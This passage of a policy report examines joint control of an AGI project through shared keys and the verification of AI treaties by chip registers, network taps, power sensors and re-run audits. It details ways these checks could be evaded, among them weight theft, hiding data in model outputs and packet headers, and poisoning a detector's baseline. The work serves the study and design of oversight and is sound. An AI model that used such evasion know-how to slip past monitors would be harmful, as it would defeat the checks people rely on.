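A neutral country such as Singapore could hold a third key to break ties, but it would then decide which of the two great powers got its way, and both would have a strong reason to bribe or threaten it. Forethought's proposal for a larger group would split the encrypted weights among the nine founders and require two-thirds of them to unlock the system. If each founder held one equal piece, six American allies could unlock it without the United States, and Washington would be unlikely to accept that.

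The parties could also set different thresholds for different orders. One key might be enough to stop the system, a majority could approve medical research, and military work or changes to the AGI itself would need every key. Somebody would still have to decide which category an order belonged to. A request to find flaws in a power grid's software, for example, could be the first step in repairing the grid or attacking it. Governments also could not sign each of the millions of small steps an AGI might take, so they would have to approve broad orders and rely on the system to interpret them as they all intended.

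Letting any one party stop the system is also dangerous. A state that had secretly built another AGI could switch off the shared one just before attacking. Even without a secret project, the threat of a shutdown would become more powerful as hospitals and factories came to depend on the system.

### What keys cannot prevent

Keys control an AGI only on machines that check for them. A thief with an unlocked copy of the weights could run it elsewhere and retrain it to obey a new controller. Encryption protects the stored file, but the chips must decrypt the weights to use them. Secure hardware can make the decrypted weights hard to extract, though perhaps not for a government that has the chips and can assign its best engineers to the task.

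A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief could send it over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. If the parties restricted all outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, sending it would take about six months, and the connection could still carry roughly 20,000 words of text per second. Hausenloy and colleagues propose cutting MAGIC's sensitive systems off from the internet altogether. Neither measure stops an insider from copying the model onto a drive, and the other parties might not notice the theft because the original would still be in place.

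The host country could also seize the site. Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches, in case the United States tries to take over the data centers once AGI exists. The switches would have to work before the host's soldiers or engineers could disconnect them. A safer design would make the system stop unless the other parties regularly approved its operation, as in Plan A. Even then, the host would keep the chips and could use them to run a stolen copy of the system.

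The 1946 proposal to spread atomic facilities among nations works less well for AGI. A country that seized one of the proposed UN plants would have gained only that plant, but any data center able to run the AGI holds all of its weights. Spreading the data centers therefore gives more governments the chance to take a complete copy. A small neutral host might be less tempted to take one, but it could not defend the data center against a great power's army.

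Britain had a similar problem with the atomic bomb. In 1943 it merged its research into the Manhattan Project, and the British and American governments agreed that neither would use the bomb without the other's consent. Britain had no physical means of enforcing this, because the United States held the bombs. In 1946 Congress largely stopped the sharing of atomic secrets, and two years later Britain gave up its say over the bomb's use.

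British scientists took their knowledge home, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, had also passed secrets to the Soviet Union. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a uranium company founded by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons program.

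Hausenloy and colleagues would do background checks, divide the research so that few people saw all of it, and forbid staff to do similar work after they left. Scientists who revealed secrets could go to prison. These rules might deter a scientist from selling secrets to a stranger, but they are weaker when the buyer is the scientist's own government, which would also be responsible for prosecuting the crime. Much of the most useful knowledge, such as which approaches failed, is also easy to remember without documents.

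### Power, delay and a head start

The most serious objection is that a single AGI would concentrate enormous power. Forethought thinks that the first project to build one might become a world government in practice. It argues that a project run by several governments is safer than one run by a single government, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. Forethought would also make the arrangement temporary and give other countries benefits and guarantees, since countries that feared domination might steal the weights or bomb the data centers. But shared keys protect only the governments that hold them. Two governments that each needed the other's approval could still agree to use the AGI against a third country, or against their own critics. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends preparing for "internal power grabs", as well as for stolen weights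 and rival AGIs.

International projects can also be slow, and Forethought concedes that bureaucracy might let competitors get ahead. It notes that Intelsat took only two years to set up after Congress passed the necessary law, and achieved global coverage five years after that. But Intelsat began among allies, with one country firmly in charge. ITER, a fusion experiment in France whose members include the United States, China and Russia, is a closer precedent for cooperation between rivals. They signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the machine in about 2016, but ITER now plans to begin research in 2034. Hausenloy and colleagues might accept such delays, since they want MAGIC to stop whenever it cannot show that the next step is safe, but this is only reassuring if nobody outside the project is moving faster.

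A member that left would also have a head start. If the United States shared its methods with China and the project then broke up, the race would resume with much of the American lead gone. China would have a similar worry about anything it had contributed, especially if the data centers were outside China. In the earlier calculation about cheating, sharing raises the value of restraint, *R*, while the project lasts. But members also learn how to build AGI, so one that left would need less time for a breakout. That lowers *d*, the chance that the others stop it in time.

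Forethought would cut countries that broke the rules out of all AI-related trade, including access to advanced chips. This could stop a small country, though probably not a great power with its own chip industry. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest letting many countries join the ban on outside development but only a few take part in the most advanced research. This would reduce leaks, but a rival great power would be unlikely to accept being excluded. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought the technology would be hard, if not impossible, to contain within a multinational project, and that this alone might justify rejecting the idea.

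### Would a joint project still need inspectors?

A joint project makes it more important to check for rival ones, because a state with a secret AGI would face opponents who had given up theirs. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, relies on a worldwide compute cap to keep the project out of a race. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for everyone outside the project. Forethought's draft would require permission above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times more, along with checks that the new model was not learning to automate AI research.

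Giving the joint project a monopoly would make it simpler for inspectors to judge whether a training run is a violation, because any large run outside the project without permission would be one, whatever its purpose. The inspectors would still have to find the run, and the chips used for a secret run might be hard to tell apart from those doing ordinary work.

States that already had AGIs would have to hand them over or delete them before the shared AGI could be the only one. Nobody could prove that every copy was gone, so each government might keep one as insurance and suspect the others of doing the same. The project could make old copies less dangerous by building a much stronger AGI, but it would then have to keep improving it, and would lose some of the freedom to go slowly that was supposed to be its main advantage.

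Less ambitious projects avoid some of these problems. One of the basic design choices Brundage lists in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* is whether a CERN for AI would replace other developers or work alongside them. Rival states could, for example, jointly study how to keep AGI under control without sharing their best models. *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. After the Baruch Plan failed, governments eventually chose partial enforcement for nuclear technology, founding the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 with far weaker powers than Baruch had wanted. A partial project for AI would be easier to agree on, but each state would keep its own AGI, and the others would still need a way to check what it was doing.

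## Can declared chips and data centers be checked?

A state could break an agreement in a secret data center or in a declared one, which it has reported to the other parties and opened to inspection. Finding secret data centers is a separate problem. At a declared data center, inspectors know where to look, but it is hard to learn what the chips are doing without also learning the owner's secrets.

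Some facts about a known site are fairly easy to establish. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors can check now or in the near future how much compute a site has, where it is, and how its operator divides it between training and inference (running a finished model).

An operator who wants to cheat at a declared facility can describe a job falsely, for example by logging the training of a new model as customer service. To catch this, inspectors must compare the log with the work the chips actually did. The operator can also run a job without logging it, so inspectors must also check whether the chips did any work that isn't in the log.

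### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent "layers" of evidence, each of which could in principle show on its own whether a state was complying. The framework covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

| Layer | What it observes | What it assumes | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
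| Security features in chips | Which software and data a chip used | Both sides can trust the chip's design and manufacture | Basic versions are common; versions fit for a treaty need research and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips | The taps cover every important link, and nobody has tampered with them | Needs development; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
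| Analog sensors | Physical signs of activity, such as power use | Inspectors can predict how much power the declared work should use | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees know | Some of those who know will speak | Ready |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in employees' accounts | Accomplices cannot all lie convincingly | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Secrets from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Spies can get access, and other states will believe them | Already in use |

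The six layers are supposed to back each other up. If each had an even chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, a cheater would get past all of them less than 2% of the time. In practice, some would fail together. A government that could frighten its engineers into silence would defeat both whistleblowing and interviews, raising its chance of escaping detection to about 6% even if the other four layers worked as before.

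The layers that rely on people need little preparation. A state would have to let foreign officials speak to some of its engineers, and the parties could protect secrets by limiting the questions to compliance. But the Soviet biological weapons program shows that even a huge workforce can keep a secret for years. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these layers would be. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified with the technical layers, but they expect states could get around those layers until engineers make substantial progress.

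### Chip registers and inspectors

The simplest technical check is to count a state's chips and establish where they are, which is the purpose of the register in the MIRI draft. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains how the parties could keep the register accurate by following each new chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a declared facility. This is practical for now because few companies can make the parts. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, for example, make the high-speed memory that leading AI chips need.

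Inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips and compare serial numbers with the register. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements, and seven of them include on-site inspectors. Many also include sealed cameras and challenge inspections.

A state would have to reveal where its computing power is and how much it has. Inspectors can count servers without seeing the models stored on them, but a visit could still help them plan sabotage. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for checks between hostile governments, therefore proposes that the parties record everyone who enters and every device they touch. Inspection teams would include people from different backgrounds who watch one another. Sensors would monitor for suspicious radio signals and sounds, and could send the inspectors only an alarm.

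A chip count only sets an upper limit on the computation a site could have done. At half speed, 100,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in a year. That is enough for some 3,000 training runs at the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, or one run at 3,000 times that limit. The site could also have spent the year on legal inference, so inspectors need to know which computations the chips ran.

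Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitoring declared sites is a solvable problem, largely because inspectors could insist that the operator turn the chips off if all the more sophisticated methods fail to show what they are doing. Someone can cut the power to a whole data center from one place, and inspectors can check that it stays off.

### Security features inside the chip

Many chips already have security features that could give inspectors more information. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its software carries an approved digital signature. Confidential computing encrypts a job while the chip is working on it and can produce a signed statement of which program is running. Baker and colleagues suggest using such features to make chips log traces of their activity, which the parties could analyze without exposing the contents.

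A treaty with a compute limit would also need a meter. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three designs:

- **Many small switches.** Up to 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip would each hold an allowance that shrinks with every authorized calculation. On an H100 they would take up less than 1% of the area. Disabling one would not disable the rest, but all of them would be physically exposed.
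- **A guard processor.** A second processor, sealed in a case with the AI chip, would watch every instruction and all the data going in and out. It is easier to protect, but everything depends on it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts its own operations to help engineers find faults. This is the cheapest option and the easiest to fake, because the chip's control software can reach the counters.

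All three would reveal very little, perhaps only a signed total of operations. But a Chinese inspector would have to trust a number from a chip that an American company designed, and an American inspector might have to trust one from a Chinese chip. Either government could have pressed the manufacturer to hide a flaw among billions of transistors.

A state might also have to replace chips that lack secure features. Whoever controls a meter that can stop a chip could use it as a weapon, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve stopping one.

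### Tapping the network

Chips working on a large model constantly exchange data, and a network tap copies that traffic without interrupting it. Where the data travels through optical fiber, the tap can be a splitter that diverts part of the light. Engineers could add taps to existing data centers without opening the chips.

The taps can send inspectors only hashes of the data and the times, while the operator keeps the data itself. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The same data always produces the same hash, almost any change produces a different one, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the original. If the inspectors later ask about a hash, the operator must produce data that matches it, so the operator cannot substitute a more innocent version.

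In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya considers three places to put the taps. The best starting point is the edge of the data center, where relatively few cables carry all communication with the outside world. Taps on the links to storage would show when chips loaded a model, read training data or saved their progress. Taps between the chips would reveal the most about the calculations, but the volume of data is so large that they would have to record a random sample. They might also have to store some of the sampled data itself, which would be more sensitive than a hash.

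The newest hardware makes the third option harder. Short links inside a rack often use copper instead of optical fiber, and passive splitters don't work on copper. Some of Google's clusters join more than 9,000 chips before any data reaches the links between clusters, so taps on those links alone could miss an entire frontier training run. Tapping copper would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters.

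### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed design for monitoring the data that enters and leaves a data center. Its Secure Gateway Device would sit on every link between the chips and the outside world. The device is meant to make it impractical for an operator to get the results of secret work out through the cables.

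The device first removes places to hide a message. Each packet has a header with some values that the sender can choose, and these choices can carry a code. At 1,000 requests per second, a customer's computer could send about 10 megabytes a day into the data center by using port 5000 for a zero and port 5001 for a one. The device therefore overwrites such values with random numbers. If either government could choose these numbers, it could use them to send its own messages. To prevent this, each side commits to a secret number before both reveal theirs, and the device combines the two. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a code too.

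It then hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the inspectors. A splitter on the line to the inspectors gives the operator a copy of what is sent, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaking out. Each side can use processors it trusts and watch what the other side's processors send. Cankaya and colleagues consider this a major advantage, because a 2026 survey found that no single technique can reliably rule out that a highly capable state has sabotaged a chip.

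Hashes could still give away secrets if each one covered too little data. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and typically has a vocabulary of about 200,000 of them. If each hash covered a single token in a standard format, the inspectors could calculate all 200,000 possible hashes in advance and use them to read the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

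Nobody has built the device yet. The team simulated it in Python, and the simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much, but the team points out that stock exchanges and military networks already use similar components at high speed. The other results are estimates. The operator of a data center with 100,000 chips would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. This is less than 1% of the cost of such a data center, and compression could greatly reduce that cost.

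The largest remaining leak is through the AI's own answers. Models choose words partly at random, and rounding differs slightly between runs, so a cheater can hide some information in the answers that re-running the work would not expose. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bit of hidden information per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which every chip runs at full capacity and the cheater controls every answer.

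Faked hardware failures would leak far less data, about one kilobit a day, so sending out a 1,000-word plan would take roughly seven weeks. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would stop most of the larger leak, and DeepSeek has published software that does this, apparently with little loss of speed.

Even a perfect gateway would not stop a secret computation inside the building, and the design does not limit hidden messages going in. The design also relies on guards to make sure data cannot leave another way, such as through a radio transmitter or a signal in the power supply. These gaps matter more for an AGI than for today's models because its most valuable output might be very short, such as the single bit needed to say which of two weapon designs would work.

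### Re-running a sample of the work

Hashes prove that the operator has kept the original data, but not that the declared program produced it. To check that, inspectors can choose a few jobs and have the operator run them again under supervision. If the log is accurate, the same model with the same input should give the same output.

If 0.1% of the jobs in a log are forbidden and inspectors re-run 3,000 jobs chosen at random, the chance that they pick no forbidden jobs is 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5%. They therefore have about a 95% chance of catching at least one, whether the log contains a million jobs or a billion. If forbidden jobs were ten times rarer, the inspectors would need to re-run ten times as many jobs for the same chance. If re-running a forbidden job exposed it only half the time, their chance with 3,000 re-runs would fall to about 78%.

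The inspectors would also have to sample by chip time rather than by log entry. A secret training run might use 0.1% of the computing time but appear as a single entry among ten million short requests. A random sample of 3,000 entries would then have only a 0.03% chance of including it. If the inspectors instead picked 3,000 random moments of chip time and re-ran the job in progress at each, the chance would be about 95%.

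They would also have to choose quickly, because a large data center could finish a forbidden run within two weeks. A monthly audit might reveal the violation only after the model had been trained.

Repeating a computation exactly is hard because computers round off numbers as they calculate. Adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the result, and a small change can lead a model to choose a different word. To allow an exact repeat, the operator would have to record details such as which requests the chips processed together and which version of the software they used. Inspectors could instead accept small differences, but cheaters could hide information in them.

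The machines that re-run the work need access to everything, including the weights and customers' messages. Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that both sides can physically guard. The *System overview* proposes cutting the machines off from all networks, repeating the calculation on separate hardware that each side trusts, releasing only an answer in an agreed format, and wiping the machines' memory. A zero-knowledge proof could instead show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its contents. The draft treats this as a backup until the technology matures.

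Isolating the cluster protects a model better than it protects an idea. If the cluster could leak only one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak out, but a page describing a better training method would take less than a minute. A government whose lead depended on a few clever techniques might therefore refuse to let a rival near the cluster, however well both sides guarded it.

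Even if a log is accurate, the parties still have to check that the work it records was legal. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes two options. The parties could restrict monitored chips to running approved models, which would stop all training at those sites. Or they could allow limited training and check each run against the limits, which Lui considers arguably harder. Checking that a chip ran an approved model would not reveal what that model would do if its government ordered it to break the treaty.

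A mismatch would not prove cheating either, since it could come from a software error or a cosmic ray that changed a bit. If operators could always blame a malfunction, inspections would deter cheating much less, but treating every error as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. The *System overview* therefore recommends that the parties measure how often false alarms occur and agree in advance on how to investigate.

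### Work that nobody logged

The 95% figure applies only to jobs in the log. If an operator leaves a forbidden job out, even re-running every job in the log would not reveal it.

Inspectors can look for unlogged work by calculating how much of a site's chip time the logged jobs leave unexplained. To do this, they need to know how many chips the site has and how long each logged job should take. Network taps help because they make their own record of the traffic, which the operator must then explain. Power sensors also help, because chips use electricity even when their work isn't logged.

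*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports a test of such a sensor. The test used a Rogowski coil, a loop placed around a power cable to measure current without cutting into the cable, to record 23.4 hours of a chip's activity. Kimpson trained a detector only on permitted work (inference and idling) and had it flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

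It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if that rate held, a data center with 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would therefore have to look for patterns across many chips, which is reasonable because a large training run would use thousands at once.

The more serious weakness is how the detector learns what normal work looks like. If the operator secretly trained a model while inspectors were making the reference recording, the detector could learn to classify training as normal. It might then miss later violations without raising any false alarms that would make anyone suspicious. Inspectors would need to control the recording or make it on a machine they had already checked.

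Companies could also report how they use all their compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular reports, checked by outside auditors, that divide compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how companies would log every job. They say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

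In a national project's data center with 100,000 H100s, 6% would be the work of 6,000 chips, which could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about two days. Such reports could show that a company had moved most of its chips from research to customers, but they could not rule out a forbidden training run.

### How ready are these methods?

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale: deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. A near-term mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, while one that requires research and development is plausible but has no working prototype. The ratings for monitoring mechanisms show how much depends on whether the operator cooperates:

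| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Deployable now |
| Software that recognizes training from usage data | Deployable now with a cooperative operator; near-term against one who tries to evade it |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
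| Compute meters inside chips | Requires research and development |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as compute meters and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are among the least mature. Ansari also noted in April that nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson's experiment has since provided a first, small-scale measurement.

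Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic because they ask a different question, whether checks would fail as the compute needed for a dangerous system shrinks. They see no fundamental breaking point at declared sites, since inspectors monitor each chip whatever the size of the cluster, although costs would rise. But they count shutting down a facility as a success, set aside commercial costs and governments' objections to foreign inspectors, and consider only specialized AI chips.

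Engineers have begun to build parts of the system. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, published in TIME in August, Perrigo (2026) reported on the small group doing this work. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm involved in the work, describes the firm's pilot system, which combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is also working on power analysis and memory wiping.

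Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. This is closer to treaty conditions than a test by the inventors would be. But a hostile government could practice in secret on its own copy of the equipment and use only the attacks that worked.

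The field of AI treaty verification is still small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a first workshop that drew about 40 people. A broader meeting in May 2026 drew over 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

### Time and money

Most of the equipment would be cheap compared with a data center. Cankaya uses the example of Colossus 1, a data center belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI that cost about $9.3 billion, and estimates that taps at the edge of the site would cost less than 0.01% of its price. Even if traffic were 100 times heavier than expected, the materials would cost about $885,000. Taps on the links to storage would add 0.3% to 0.5%, and taps on the optical links between chips another 0.2% to 1.5%, or roughly $19 million to $140 million. These estimates do not include guards, inspectors or the machines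 for re-running work.

Time is a bigger problem. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration of their gateway in a few months. The *System overview* sets targets for a system that governments could install in weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has met these targets at full scale. For copper links, Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start.

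Security features in chips would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years for the new chips to become widespread enough. If manufacturers had begun in April 2026, the chips would reach that point between late 2031 and spring 2034. The MIRI draft's 120-day deadline for declaring large clusters would pass long before then, so for years its inspectors would have to work with chips not designed for inspection.

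Until better verification tools exist, states could still agree to shut down data centers. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably require this, relying on inspectors and satellites, and that verification tools would allow the data centers to reopen. The cost of idle data centers gives governments a strong financial reason to develop those tools. If the cost of a $9.3 billion data center is spread over five years, each idle month wastes about $155 million, which is more than even the most expensive taps between its chips would cost.

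## Could a state hide a forbidden project?

Checks at declared facilities do not detect chips that a government never reported. But to train a forbidden model in secret, a state would need those chips, somewhere to put them, a lot of electricity, and people who kept quiet, each of which can leave evidence.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assess ways to detect a forbidden project. They consider a government that spends billions of dollars on AI, and perhaps billions more on evading the checks. They warn against assuming that a state could not do something merely because companies avoid it to save money. They want verification to make violations at least a hundred times harder, so that a training run that would take two months in the open would take more than 16 years in secret.

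Scher and Thiergart rate satellites, spies, financial records, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible ways to look for a forbidden project, because governments already know how to use them. These methods might still miss a well-hidden project. Scher and Thiergart also have low confidence in most of their ratings, which assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks. They would rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory onward, because they expect that a state with enough chips could too easily hide a data center.

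### Counting the chips

Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could compare their production and sales records with the register of declared chips. But with so many chips to count, even a small percentage error would leave many unaccounted for.

If factories have made 5 million chips and the register can be wrong by 2%, 100,000 chips could be missing without anyone noticing. At half speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The missing chips could do that much work in about 58 days. If leading developers have kept increasing their training compute four- to fivefold a year, the missing chips would need 14 to 19 months to match the training compute of a leading model from December 2026.

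Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, counts a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips as equal to about 18 H100s. With 100,000 B200s, the two times fall to about 26 days and six to eight months.

The real stock is larger than 5 million. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million leading AI chips, and 2% of that would be about 400,000. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Finding a chip is also harder than identifying its owner. Epoch had located only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large data centers.

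Like the job logs at declared sites, a chip register can be accurate but incomplete. If 2% of the listed chips had disappeared, a random check of 150 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, but checking listed chips would not reveal any that were never listed.

A gap in a state's chip records would not prove cheating, since owners lose track of chips and scrap broken ones. In 2003 Japan said it could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium at its Tokai plant, about 3% of what the plant had separated since 1977 and enough for some 25 bombs. Japanese officials blamed measurement errors and plutonium left in waste. Chips are easier to count than plutonium dissolved in acid, but a government with 100,000 missing chips could offer a similar excuse.

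### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

American export controls give some idea of how well a government can track chips today. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence that chips were being diverted. On December 3, 2026, he told a US Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. He also said that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

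Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. Futurism describes Chinese engineers flying to countries such as Malaysia to use American chips in rented data centers. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier partly by evading export controls. A treaty register might work better than export controls, because inspectors would follow each chip instead of relying on sellers and customs officers. But smuggling would be harder to detect if the government itself were helping the smugglers.

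A register based on foreign sales would miss the chips that China makes for itself. In June 2025 a US Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 chips in 2025, or 100,000 more than the official's maximum. Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's best, so a secret project would need more of them, but an error of that size would still matter.

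Inspectors inside the factories could narrow the gap. Scher and Thiergart think governments could arrange inspections in less than a year if they wanted to. A secret factory is less of a worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think the plants that make leading chips are too large and complex to build covertly.

### Satellites and electricity

A large data center is hard to hide because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat, which it has to get rid of. The outward signs become ordinary as the site gets smaller:

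| H100s at one site | Power | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 megawatts | A huge electricity supply and cooling system |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Rows of cooling towers beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

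Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that looks for data centers in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. They conclude that satellites can find most sites with 10,000 or more H100s if nobody is trying to hide them. If a state is trying to hide a site, they can't rule out that it could conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult.

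A state could also split the training across several small sites. Scher and Thiergart note that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and that 20 such sites would hold 100,000 chips. If splitting the training raised its cost by 30%, a determined government could easily afford it.

Parshall is more hopeful because power companies can measure much smaller loads than satellites can detect. With cooling, even 16 H100s use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 homes. Sacramento's power company has flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at roughly 4,000 sites, by Parshall's estimate, and each site used about as much as 16 H100s. The power company compared the electricity entering each part of its network with what its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more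 than 80%.

If the chips shared a meter with a large business, inspectors might have to visit possible hosts at random. Parshall calculates that in the worst case, inspectors would need about 800 visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding at least one site of a secret 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP training run within two years. They would need 6,700 visits a year for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and 40,000 for 10<sup>25</sup>. Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites. For comparison, American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. The MIRI draft's limit is lower still, at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and random visits would have little chance of catching a run just above it.

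These figures also assume that inspectors can trust the electricity data and that they find the chips whenever they visit the right place. Both assumptions are reasonable for a government policing its own companies, but a government that was cheating could falsify the data it gave foreign inspectors or generate power off the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that naval reactors already produce tens to hundreds of megawatts.

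*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train a model under water on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only in demanding conditions. The main obstacle is that large training runs need a lot of hands-on repair. Underwater microphones could help find such a site if the parties agreed to place them in likely areas.

Governments would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. American negotiators wanted at least seven inspections a year, and Soviet negotiators offered three. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgments rather than technical calculations. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests.

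### Networks, money and people

A project spread over many sites would also produce network traffic between them. In conventional training, the chips exchange updates at every step, which would create conspicuous traffic between distant buildings. Newer methods reduce this traffic by letting each site work alone for a while before sharing its progress. Parshall's main estimates assume each site has a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which many ordinary offices have. Spies might learn more by intercepting messages between the people running the project than by monitoring this traffic.

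Tracking spending has a similar limit. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion. A private company would struggle to hide a purchase that size, but a great power could hide it in a secret military budget.

People may be the best source of evidence, because they can reveal a project of any size. Scher and Thiergart suggest interviews, asylum, and ways for whistleblowers to report that can withstand intense state surveillance. The MIRI draft also includes interviews and asylum. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

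The more people a secret project involves, the more likely it is that someone will reveal it. If each person has a 1% chance of talking in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one talks that year is about 18% with 20 people and 63% with 100. A project spread over many sites would need technicians and electricians as well as researchers. Parshall estimates that each group of 16 chips would need about one repair visit a year. But fear can keep a workforce quiet, as it did in the Soviet biological weapons program, and AI systems could replace many of the researchers.

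Readers discussing *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* on LessWrong also objected that governments would keep inspectors out of classified sites. One answer was to track chips so that no classified site could get enough of them. Scher and Thiergart would also keep AI data centers away from military bases, so that a state could not refuse an inspection by claiming it would expose other secrets. Neither measure helps with chips that went missing before tracking began.

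### How long could it stay hidden?

Nuclear history suggests that a state can hide a site for years. An Iranian exile group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, about two years after construction began. US officials later said that Syria had started building its secret reactor in 2001, but they did not get decisive evidence of it until 2007. International inspectors were visiting declared sites in both countries at the time. By comparison, 100,000 hidden H100 chips could do as much computation in two months as it took to train Grok 4.

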